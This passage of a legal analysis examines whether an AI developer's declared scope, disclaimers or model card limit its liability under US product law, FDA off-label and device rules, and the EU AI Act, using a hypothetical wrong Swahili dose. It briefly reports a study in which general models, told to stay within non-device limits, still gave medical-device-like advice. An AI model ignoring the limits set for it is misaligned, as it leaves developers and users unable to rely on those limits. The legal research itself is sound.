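*Phillips* is the most useful of the three cases to a developer because it gives weight to the maker's own account of whom the product is for. But its authority is uneven. No majority joined the lead opinion's reasoning, and three judges favoured the Restatement's approach. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania overruled *Azzarello*, an older decision the lead opinion had relied on. Federal judges have still continued to apply the intended-user rule, as in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Muniz v. Stober*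 (2023).

*Muniz* also shows that the rule may do little to protect the maker of a general-purpose product. Josue Muniz nearly lost his hand in a machine that cut plastic sheets. The manufacturer pointed to instructions that only one man should operate it, whereas Muniz worked in a team of four. The judge said that courts should look to manuals and labels to find a product's intended use, but he held that Muniz was, in general, using the machine for its intended purpose of cutting plastic. Ignoring the instructions was at most misuse, a separate defence that requires unforeseeable or outrageous conduct. The judge refused to dismiss the case before trial.

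By the same reasoning, someone who asks a chat model a question in Swahili is using it for its general purpose of answering questions. The developer's list of supported languages would then be an instruction that she didn't follow. An age limit is more likely to protect the developer. The judge in *Muniz* cited a 2017 decision that a child six years below the recommended age for a motorbike was not an intended user. A Pennsylvania developer might therefore defeat a strict liability claim by a nine-year-old whom its terms exclude, but still have to defend a negligence claim over the same conversation.

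### When a warning is not enough

A developer might accept that the use was foreseeable and point to its warning. Under comment j of an earlier version of the Restatement, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. The newer comment l, quoted in *Remove Child Before Washing*, is stricter: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." If a maker can reasonably design a danger out, it should do so. If it can't, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

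In a case decided by the Texas Supreme Court in 1998, a worker had mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a prominent label that warned against it and showed a person being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. The court ruled in his favour after his lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* told companies that they could not rely on warnings alone.

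Other states give warnings more weight. In 2023 an Indiana appeals court ruled for the manufacturer in a case where someone had died after cutting into an empty drum with a flame, despite a large label warning against it. The court held that ignoring the label was misuse as a matter of law. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that Arizona, New Jersey and North Carolina also have statutes that can protect manufacturers when people ignore warnings.

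Even there, the warning must be adequate, which depends partly on where it appears. In June 2025 a federal judge in Florida told Tesla that putting warnings in an owner's manual did not settle whether they were adequate, because their location and manner of delivery also mattered. The driver's failure to read the manual did not end the claim. Users have even less direct access to a language limit in a model card than drivers have to a manual in the glovebox.

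Warning against a use also carries a risk for the developer, because a claimant can cite the warning as evidence that the developer foresaw the use. Meta's acknowledgement that Llama 3.1 may produce text in other languages would be useful to such a claimant. Not warning would be worse, because users wouldn't know about a hidden danger and would have a claim for failure to warn. In Compliance Magazine notes that a misuse nobody could have predicted at the time of sale may become foreseeable as reports accumulate, and the manufacturer may then have to warn existing customers or recall the product. Recalling downloaded copies of a model is impractical, so the developer could only warn users.

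### Contract terms and people who never agreed to them

Unlike a warning, which gives people information they might use to avoid harm, a disclaimer is meant to remove the developer's liability for it. Under section 18 of the Restatement, disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for injury to a person by a new product. In states that follow this rule, a clause that caps damages at $100 is therefore weak protection against a claim for poisoning, even by a customer who clicked "agree".

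A declared scope is an even weaker defense against people who never accepted the developer's terms. Courts once required privity, a contract between the injured person and the maker, but American law has largely abandoned that requirement. In *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc*, a federal appeals court applying Michigan law held that a bystander injured by a parked Volkswagen bus could sue, because the distributor and manufacturer could have foreseen that people would park the buses where children were playing. Even the narrow rule in *Phillips* doesn't restore privity, because an adult who borrows a lighter is still an intended user.

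Contract terms can still affect which company ultimately pays. An indemnity, such as the one in the Llama licence, can shift the bill to the licensee if the licensee has the money. Terms also matter more when the loss is purely financial, because courts generally leave such losses to contract law. A shop that loses sales because a model mistranslated its website therefore has a much weaker claim than someone who took too much medicine because of a model's error.

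### The European directive

In the EU, the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 law, expressly counts software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that releases a model without charge could still be acting commercially, for example if it collects personal data in return, so publishing a model's weights does not automatically exempt the company.

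In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. Someone given the wrong dosage by a chat model would therefore have to argue that the software malfunctioned, and it is unclear how courts will separate the malfunction from the information.

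Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product and its "reasonably foreseeable use". A declared scope is part of the presentation, so courts must take it into account. But according to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 15 prevents companies from excluding or limiting their liability to the injured person by contract. Courts may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but not merely because a third party also contributed to the damage. They can also order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases may presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.

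The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the previous rules still cover older products. Member states must also write the directive into national law by that date. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company, although national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Anyone judging a particular claim therefore needs to know when the developer put the model on the market and when the relevant country's new law took effect.

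### New American rules for AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer could not, for example, defend itself by claiming that the model produced a harmful answer in Swahili autonomously. The law keeps other defences open, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen a use outside its declared scope.

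Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. If enacted as introduced, the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. That would settle whether software is a product, which state courts now have to decide for themselves. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Its design test resembles the Restatement's, so developers would still be arguing about foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives.

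### The Swahili dose as a product claim

Suppose the Swahili speaker takes the dose the model gave her and damages her liver. In a state that follows the Restatement, foreseeability is probably the easiest part of her case to prove. Millions of people speak Swahili, and the developer trained the model on Swahili text and left it able to reply in the language. If the developer also has logs of Swahili conversations, it can hardly argue that her use was unforeseeable. She typed a question into a product made for answering questions, which is not misuse in any ordinary sense.

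Her difficulties are with other parts of the claim. She has to persuade the court that the model is a product and that her complaint concerns its design, despite the mushroom case. She also needs to propose a reasonable alternative design. For example, the model could decline to give doses in languages where nobody has checked its answers, and refer the user to a pharmacist. The developer might reply that this rule would also withhold correct answers from people who have no pharmacist nearby, and the court would have to weigh that loss against the harm the rule prevents. To prove causation, she would need medical evidence that the dose injured her and some reason to think that a refusal would have stopped her taking it. A jury might also reduce her damages if the packet stated the right dose in a language she could read.

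The missing entry in the model card barely helps the developer's defence here, because it doesn't mention medicine or any danger and she never saw it. A short message in Swahili above the answer, saying that the developer had not checked the model's medical advice in that language, would be a much better defence. That defence might succeed in Indiana but could still fail in Texas if leaving out the dose was a practical alternative.

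If she gave the medicine to her child, the child would have a separate claim. In Pennsylvania the developer could argue that neither of them was an intended user, but *Muniz* makes that argument doubtful for the mother, and both could still sue for negligence.

The result could be different for another language. Suppose the question came in a language with a few hundred speakers, which the developer had never knowingly included in the training data and which had never appeared in its logs. The developer could then make a fairly strong argument that it had no reason to expect the conversation. That defence would rest on the facts about the language and its use, and would be almost as strong if the model card had no list of languages.

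## Testing the comparison with off-label drugs and medical devices

Under product liability law, makers must account for foreseeable uses of their products. Medicine looks like an exception, because American doctors routinely prescribe drugs for purposes the manufacturer never declared, and the manufacturer does not break the law merely by knowing about it. But drug law allows this under conditions that a chat model rarely meets, so a developer can't easily claim the same treatment by stating what its model is for and leaving other uses to people's own judgment.

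### How off-label use works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, which the manufacturer prints on the label along with the doses and the kinds of patient they cover. The manufacturer must first show, normally through clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective for those uses. But the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so once the drug is on sale, a doctor may prescribe it for another disease, at another dose or to a younger patient. This is called off-label use, and it is common. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of the use of the drugs they sampled was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

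The manufacturer has much less freedom than the doctor. Federal law generally prohibits it from selling a drug or device without approved labelling for every intended use, as the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, explains in *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022). If a company promotes an unapproved use, the FDA can treat the promotion as evidence that the company intends a use its label does not cover. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18, for whom it was not approved. Free speech protections place some limit on such cases. In *United States v. Caronia*, also in 2012, a federal appeals court threw out a sales representative's conviction because the government had prosecuted him for truthful speech about a lawful use.

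A drug company cannot exclude teenagers on the label and then have its sales staff promote the drug for them. It is harder to say what a company is responsible for when it knows about an off-label use but does nothing to encourage it.

### What the maker's knowledge proves

The FDA defines "intended uses" in two nearly identical regulations, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices. Both refer to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Under the device version, *Meaning of intended uses*, the FDA can infer that intent from what they say or write, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it, so the label is only one piece of evidence about what a product is for.

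Both regulations once required a manufacturer to provide labelling for uses it knew of, even if it did not offer the product for them. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes the old provision. Read literally, it could have put a company in breach as soon as the company learned that doctors were using its product in other ways. The FDA proposed removing the provision in 2015 and did so in August 2021, in its final rule *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021). It also added that it will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using the product that way, though such knowledge still counts when it comes with other evidence. The drug regulation has matching words, which the law firm King & Spalding sets out alongside the old text.

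That protection is narrow. For devices, it covers only those that the FDA has approved, cleared, authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only their use by health care providers. Neither condition holds when a member of the public asks a general chat model about a dose. A developer with logs full of such questions therefore falls under the general rule to which the protection is an exception. That rule lists knowingly supplying a product for an unlabelled purpose among the circumstances that may show intent. The FDA would still have to conclude from all the evidence that the developer intended a medical use, but the developer could not cite a rule that its knowledge alone is not enough.

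### Warnings about uses the label leaves out

A maker can acquire duties related to an unapproved use that it did not intend. Under 21 CFR 201.57(c)(6), the FDA may require a specific warning on a drug's label about an unapproved use if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for that use and it carries a clinically significant risk. The warning informs doctors of the risk without approving the use.

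Injured patients have made similar arguments in court. In *McNeil v. Wyeth* (5th Cir. 2006), a doctor kept a patient on metoclopramide, a reflux drug, for more than a year, and she developed tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that can be permanent. According to the drug's label, treatment for longer than 12 weeks had not been evaluated and could not be recommended. The trial judge ruled for Wyeth, but the Fifth Circuit revived her claim because a jury could find that the label misled doctors about how much long use increased the risk.

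That label is uncomfortably close to what developers write. Meta's statement that it has not evaluated Muse Glimmer in every language likewise discloses that evidence is missing, but not what goes wrong in the unevaluated languages. If the developer has test results showing that wrong answers are several times as common in an unlisted language, *McNeil* suggests that "not evaluated" is an inadequate description.

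A manufacturer has to warn only of risks it knew of or should have known of. In *Rodriguez v. Stryker*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 2012, a surgeon had used a pump to deliver anaesthetic into a patient's shoulder joint after an operation in 2004. The FDA had not cleared the pump for use in joints, and the patient lost cartilage. The court ruled for the manufacturer because the medical literature of 2004 had not revealed that danger. A manufacturer that knew surgeons were using its pump in joints would not necessarily have known that this use destroys cartilage.

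For a model, the gap between the two kinds of knowledge is usually smaller. The harm from pain pumps showed up in patients only after years of operations. A developer can run the Swahili dosing test described earlier before anyone takes a tablet, and if it didn't, a court might well ask why.

### When software counts as a medical device

A maker's stated purpose can matter more for software than for a drug, because it helps determine whether medical device law applies to the software at all. If it does, a maker in the EU must show that the product meets safety and performance requirements and mark it "CE" before selling it.

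In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), the EU's Court of Justice set a rule that favours manufacturers. The Dutch firm BioSemi sold cognitive science researchers a system called ActiveTwo, which records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. BioSemi stated on its website and in its sales material that ActiveTwo was not designed or intended for diagnosing or treating disease. Brain Products, which sold a comparable CE-marked system for clinical use, argued that ActiveTwo also needed the mark because doctors could use it for diagnosis.

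According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), the court sided with BioSemi, holding that a manufacturer need not certify a product as a medical device if it did not conceive the product for medical purposes. The judges observed that the legislation referred throughout to patients, whereas BioSemi's customers tested healthy volunteers. They also cited a recital, part of the law's preamble, under which general-purpose software is not a medical device just because someone uses it in a healthcare setting. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had suggested an exception for products that by their nature can only be meant for medicine, whatever their makers call them. The court did not take up this suggestion, and the exception would not cover a general-purpose model anyway.

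*Brain Products* interpreted a directive that the EU has since replaced with its Medical Devices Regulation. On 2 July 2026 the court applied the regulation in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a case about blank identification wristbands for patients. The manufacturer had advertised them with statistics on medical errors and a reminder to check that each patient gets the right drug at the right dose. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the court held that a product is a medical device only if the manufacturer's statements about its use indicate a medical purpose and the product is objectively capable of serving one. The wristbands met neither condition, since the advertising described them only as a way to identify patients and a name badge would have done the same job.

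For a chat model, the second condition is the easier one to meet. In the earlier *Snitem* case, the court treated software as a device if it processed a particular patient's data to produce information that helps a doctor, and excluded software that only stores or transmits data. *Is my product a medical device?*, by the law firm Sidley, lists outputs that make an AI tool more likely to count as a device, including ranking possible diagnoses, recommending treatment and suggesting doses. A general assistant does all of these on request, but its developer has not said it is for these uses, so it probably remains outside the regulation.

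The exemption depends on the developer being consistent. Osborne Clarke warns that a company cannot take a product outside the regulation by deleting medical language if the product still falls within the definition. That is slightly at odds with a test that requires a stated medical purpose. The best explanation is probably that the court reads everything the manufacturer supplies as a recipient would, so a disclaimer in the terms will not cancel a medical purpose that is plain from the sales page.

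Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has taken much the same position. It wrote in a 2023 blog post that a language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directed it only at general purposes and made no medical claims, but that a model adapted for or directed towards medicine probably was one. In its guidance on medical software, the agency rejects general disclaimers such as "this product is not a medical device" if the developer states or implies medical claims elsewhere.

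### The American position on health chatbots

American law also defines a device by its intended use in diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can consider a product's design and distribution as well as the maker's words, so a disclaimer should in theory carry less weight there than in Europe. In practice, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that general chatbots did not currently fall under the FDA's purview, and that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them but none that used generative AI.

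This is partly deliberate. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (television interview, quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*). In January 2026 the agency loosened its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Makary presented both documents as a way to promote AI, although neither specifically mentions it (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

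In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It proposes to judge risk along two dimensions. One is what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself. The other is what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. A disclaimer is on neither scale. But the scheme applies only to software that is already a device, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle which functions are. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away, and the FDA itself stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not even draft guidance. Hundreds of comments had arrived by November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

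Developers have begun to sell products with "health" in the name. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their medical records and get help understanding test results and preparing for appointments. OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports medical care without replacing it.

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), argue that the disclaimer should not work. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely bring health questions to ChatGPT. They contend that if OpenAI then builds a health product without guardrails against diagnosis, their absence is part of the design, and the FDA may treat design as evidence of intent.

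A lack of guardrails does not by itself show that a product has a medical purpose. An encyclopaedia has no guardrails against self-diagnosis either, and nobody thinks its publisher intends it as a diagnostic instrument. Martin and Peile's other evidence is stronger. A company that invites people to upload their test results and then discusses the results with them has done much to suggest a medical purpose. The developer of a general assistant has done less, even if its model gives the same answers. On this reasoning, the notice "not medical advice" protects a developer most when it matches how the developer presents the product, and least when the product is built around the user's medical records.

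### Models that give medical advice anyway

A stated purpose would be a better guide to a model's behaviour if the model kept to it. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (*npj Digital Medicine*), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two general models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, would keep to one. They tried to limit the models to the kinds of decision support that, under FDA guidance, do not count as a device.

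The researchers wrote inputs in which a clinician describes a case, asks for advice and asks again as the patient's condition changes. They gave the models either one or several examples of answers that would not qualify a model as a device, and ran every combination of inputs five times because the answers vary. Across a broad range of clinical settings, the models still gave support that would qualify them as devices. They did so most often in emergencies, which matters because the FDA assumes in its guidance that clinicians cannot properly review software's advice when they have no time to do so.

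In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both models recommended calling the emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considers reasonable for a bystander. Both also recommended giving oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which require training. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that if the FDA approved a language model as a medical device for one use, it would be very hard to limit the model to that use. He said one remedy would be better ways of preventing "off-label" uses.

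Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely. The study also tested instructions in the prompt, not a filter that checks each answer before the user gets it. It is still good evidence that describing a model's purpose does not necessarily confine the model to it, even when the developer gives the description to the model as well as to the customer.

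*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a more recent trial, examined what happens when ordinary people use the advice. It gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some worked with one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with those models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. These were 2024 models too, so the exact figures are out of date. But much of the drop occurred because people left out details when they consulted the model or did not pick the right suggestion from several, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

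### Where the comparison breaks down

That trial bears on the biggest difference between a chatbot and an off-label drug, which is the prescriber. A doctor has a medical education, a licence that can be revoked and usually the patient's history, so the law can leave off-label use to the doctor's judgment. In most states a drug company meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, a rule known as the learned intermediary doctrine. When a patient asks a chat model directly, nobody has the doctor's role, and a warning in a model card reaches no one who could act on it for the patient.

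The comparison with off-label prescribing is closer when a clinician uses the model, but even then health care providers do not accept that responsibility moves to them. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups have lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in avoiding responsibility themselves. But a doctor consulting a general model has little that compares with the trial data, published cases and detailed label available when prescribing a drug off-label.

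The second difference is in the evidence. An off-label drug has been through trials for some other use, so its maker knows a fair amount about its side effects and safe doses. The term "off-label" also implies that the drug has approved uses with demonstrated benefits. A general model has no equivalent set of approved uses. The developer chose its list of supported languages without having to prove anything to a regulator, and in the tests described earlier a supported language was not always safer than an unsupported one. Calling Swahili an "off-label language" wrongly implies that the listed languages have been proven in the way a drug's approved uses have.

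Medical devices set a weaker standard than drugs. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports on an analysis of 1,357 AI devices listed by the FDA in December 2025. Researchers had tested only three for whether they improved patients' health. Manufacturers could often get a device cleared by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing one. A developer could fairly reply that official approval would not prove its model improved patients' health either.

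A drug company's sales staff also may not promote uses that its label leaves out. No comparable rule requires a developer to make its advertising consistent with its model card. If developers want the freedom that drug companies have over off-label uses, it would be reasonable to ask them to accept the same restraint and advertise only what they are prepared to support.

Part of the comparison still holds. The law permits off-label prescribing because it helps people whom the approved uses leave out, such as patients with diseases so rare that a company may never find it worthwhile to run a trial. Speakers of less common languages would lose help in much the same way if models refused every request outside their declared scope.

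Off-label prescribing to children is the closest parallel to using a model outside its declared scope. For decades doctors had to guess at children's doses because manufacturers had tested their drugs only on adults. Congress left the practice legal and offered companies six more months of market exclusivity for studying their drugs in children, and in 2003 it began requiring such studies for many new drugs. Widespread off-label use became a reason to collect the missing evidence. The FDA can likewise require a warning about an off-label use based on how common and how dangerous it is, whether or not the maker approves of it.

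### The Swahili dose under these rules

Whether the model is a medical device depends on whether the developer intends it for medicine, so leaving Swahili off the list of languages has almost no bearing on device law. A statement such as "not intended for medical use" would be relevant. In the EU, it would probably keep a general assistant outside the Medical Devices Regulation, even though suggesting a dose is a medical function, provided that the developer's marketing did not contradict it. In the United States, the FDA is not currently pursuing such products. If that changed, the developer could not invoke the 2021 protection, because the FDA has not authorised its model and the woman asking is not a health care provider.

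A developer would still have a duty to warn even if its model fell outside device law. Suppose its logs contain thousands of dosing questions in Swahili, and its tests show that the model often answers them incorrectly. Common use and serious risk lead the FDA to require a warning on a drug, and both are present here. *McNeil* suggests that the developer should disclose the error rate, not merely the lack of evaluation. If the developer has never run the tests, it may try the argument that succeeded in *Rodriguez*, that nobody knew of the danger, but this is much harder to sustain when an inexpensive test would have revealed it. Because patients use the model without a doctor as intermediary, the warning has to reach them directly.

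A clinic that sets up the model to answer patients' dosing questions on its messaging line has given it a medical purpose of its own. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a distributor or seller that intends a different use from the original maker's must supply labelling for that use. In its discussion paper, the FDA likewise expects the manufacturer of a finished device to evaluate it, even when another company trained the underlying model. The clinic could also restore the missing intermediary by having a nurse approve each answer before it goes out. That would bring the case close to ordinary off-label prescribing, as long as the nurse reads Swahili and has time to check the dose.

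## Finding which uses a statute ties the duty to

A developer whose model isn't covered by medical device law may still be covered by a statute written for AI. Such statutes usually impose duties before anyone is hurt, such as testing a system or documenting its limits. A legislature can tie these duties to the uses a developer declares, can foresee, or deliberately pursues. Suppose a developer forbids customers to screen job applicants with its chat model, does nothing to encourage them, and knows that many do it anyway. The developer owes no duty for that use if the statute covers only declared uses, and probably none if it covers only uses the developer pursues, but it does owe one if the statute covers foreseeable uses.

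Many statutes mix these approaches. A law may define the systems it regulates by what developers write about them, then require the developers of those systems to deal with foreseeable misuse. Someone judging the effect of a declared limit has to check the definitions, the duties and the exemptions separately.

### Declared purpose and foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, starts from the use the developer declares. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended by its provider (the act's word for the developer), "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. A list of supported languages could be a condition of use, so if the list omits Swahili, the developer could argue that use in Swahili is outside the model's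 intended purpose. But because advertising counts too, a developer can't define the purpose in the model card alone.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. "Misuse" implies no blame, so a Swahili speaker who asks an honest question about a painkiller could be misusing the model in this sense.

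The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6 sets out two routes into that category, both of which depend on the system's intended use. The first covers products and their safety components if they fall under an EU product law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, and need an outside body's assessment before sale. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use that poses no significant risk, such as a narrow procedural task.

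The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Article 9 requires it to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 13 requires its instructions to disclose foreseeable circumstances in either kind of use that may cause harm. The provider therefore can't limit its testing to the system's declared scope.

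The duty to fix what the tests reveal is weaker. As adopted in 2024, Article 9 ties the required countermeasures to the risks of intended use. According to the act's preamble, providers need not give a system additional training to address foreseeable misuse, but are encouraged to consider it. On that reading, a provider that finds its high-risk system fails in an unlisted language could warn its customers and not retrain the system.

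None of this applies to a system that is not high-risk, so a great deal depends on classification.

### How the Commission reads a broad description

The developer of a chat assistant rarely names one purpose for it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, wrote that the concept of intended purpose "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. He noted that some providers were already trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies.

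Three paragraphs in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) address whether that works. Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose and adds that foreseeable misuse is, by definition, use outside that purpose. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and envisaged uses so that its scope is unambiguous. If they intend it for various contexts, they should describe those too, so that an authority can tell whether any of them is high-risk.

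Paragraph 12 covers providers who present a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". The Commission will treat the intended purpose of such a system as including high-risk uses, particularly if those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. It will look at contracts, terms of service, usage policies and promotional material as well as the instructions.

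Merely stating that high-risk uses are excluded, for example in the terms of service, is "insufficient" if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning effectively provides for or promotes those uses. The Commission wants providers to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials.

Some existing policies would probably not count as exclusions. Anthropic's usage policy, for instance, allows recommendations about medication if a qualified person reviews them first, and a provider that sets conditions for a use hasn't really excluded it. Such a condition may well be a better safety rule than a ban that everyone ignores.

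### Misuse that turns into purpose

Paragraphs 10 and 12 look circular when read together. Foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose, yet the Commission may place a use inside the intended purpose partly because the provider could foresee it. If an employer pastes 40 CVs into a chat assistant and asks for the best five, it seems that this use could be both foreseeable misuse and part of the intended purpose.

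Most of the contradiction disappears if an authority takes the steps in order. It first works out the intended purpose from everything the provider has published. If the description is broad and nothing in it rules out hiring, foreseeability helps the authority decide what the description covers. The authority classes the remaining uses as misuse only after that. A provider that never mentions hiring therefore has a high-risk system. If the provider excludes hiring in all its documents and never advertises it, the employer is misusing a system that is not high-risk. If the provider excludes hiring in its terms but shows customers on its website how to rank candidates, the exclusion fails.

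The outcome is still strange. A provider that consistently excludes CV sorting may foresee it just as clearly as one that doesn't, and may have thousands of examples in its logs. But it need not evaluate this misuse under Article 9, which creates duties about foreseeable misuse only for a system that is already high-risk because of some other, intended use. In American product liability, a maker can't make a use unforeseeable by forbidding it, as the Goodyear tyre case showed. A carefully drafted exclusion probably has much more effect on classification under the AI Act.

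It is less clear whether a model's behaviour can undo an exclusion. Paragraph 12 mentions the provider's presentation, examples and positioning, and an assistant's ranking of candidates on request is not obviously any of these. A sample prompt displayed in the app would probably count as an example. Meta's suggested system prompt for Llama 4 might too, since it invites conversation in languages Meta does not list as supported.

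### If the user sets the purpose

Providers can reasonably argue against paragraph 12 that a general assistant has no particular purpose until somebody gives it one, so the employer who pastes in the CVs has turned it into a hiring tool and should answer for that. Article 25 offers some support, because anyone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on a provider's duties, and that rule would apply in far fewer cases if most broadly described assistants were high-risk from the start. The definition in Article 3(12) also depends on what the provider specified, and a provider that never mentions hiring has specified nothing about it.

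The Court of Justice's recent ruling on hospital wristbands supports the same conclusion, because under it a manufacturer that states no medical purpose stays outside device law. Under paragraph 12, stating no purpose has the opposite effect. The two laws define intended purpose in similar terms, so a provider could ask the court to interpret them the same way.

But Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is hard to reconcile with the providers' argument. It sets out what authorities should do if a general-purpose system that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose appears not to comply with the act. Such a rule would be odd if these systems became high-risk only through what a user did with them. Much of the work under Article 9 would also never get done if an employer with a subscription were solely responsible, because the employer can't inspect the training data or redesign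 the model.

The Commission's reading seems strong against a provider that sells its assistant to businesses for any office task, but weaker against one that has said nothing about intended uses. Whichever reading prevails, employers have reason to track how their staff use AI, and Bertuzzi warned of significant risk for companies that do not.

### Draft guidance and postponed dates

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. They will probably still matter a good deal in practice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard regards them as a strong indication of how the Commission will assess systems and expects national authorities to take the same approach.

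The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. It had apparently not done so by 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) did not mention adoption among the latest developments. Paragraph 12 could therefore still change.

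In mid-2026 the EU amended the act to delay these duties, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. The amending law is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Under a transitional provision, systems on the market before a cut-off date come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. That provision may not exempt chat assistants for long, since their developers replace the underlying models so often.

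### Bans that an exclusion clause does not satisfy

The European Commission counts nine practices that the act bans, including harmful manipulation, exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

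A declared scope offers less protection under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. These cover systems with the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Age is one of the listed vulnerabilities. If a companion app exploited the immaturity of fourteen-year-olds and led them to harm themselves, its developer could not safely rely on a minimum age of 18 in its terms, because the ban does not depend on whom the developer meant to serve.

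Some of the other bans refer to purpose. The ban on emotion recognition, for example, covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", which is hard to apply to a general assistant that can guess a worker's mood from a voice recording. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission said that providers, including those of general-purpose systems, should not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave or be used in a prohibited way. It also expects them to build in effective, verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as this is feasible and proportionate. Their contracts with deployers should exclude prohibited uses, and they should explain what human oversight the system needs.

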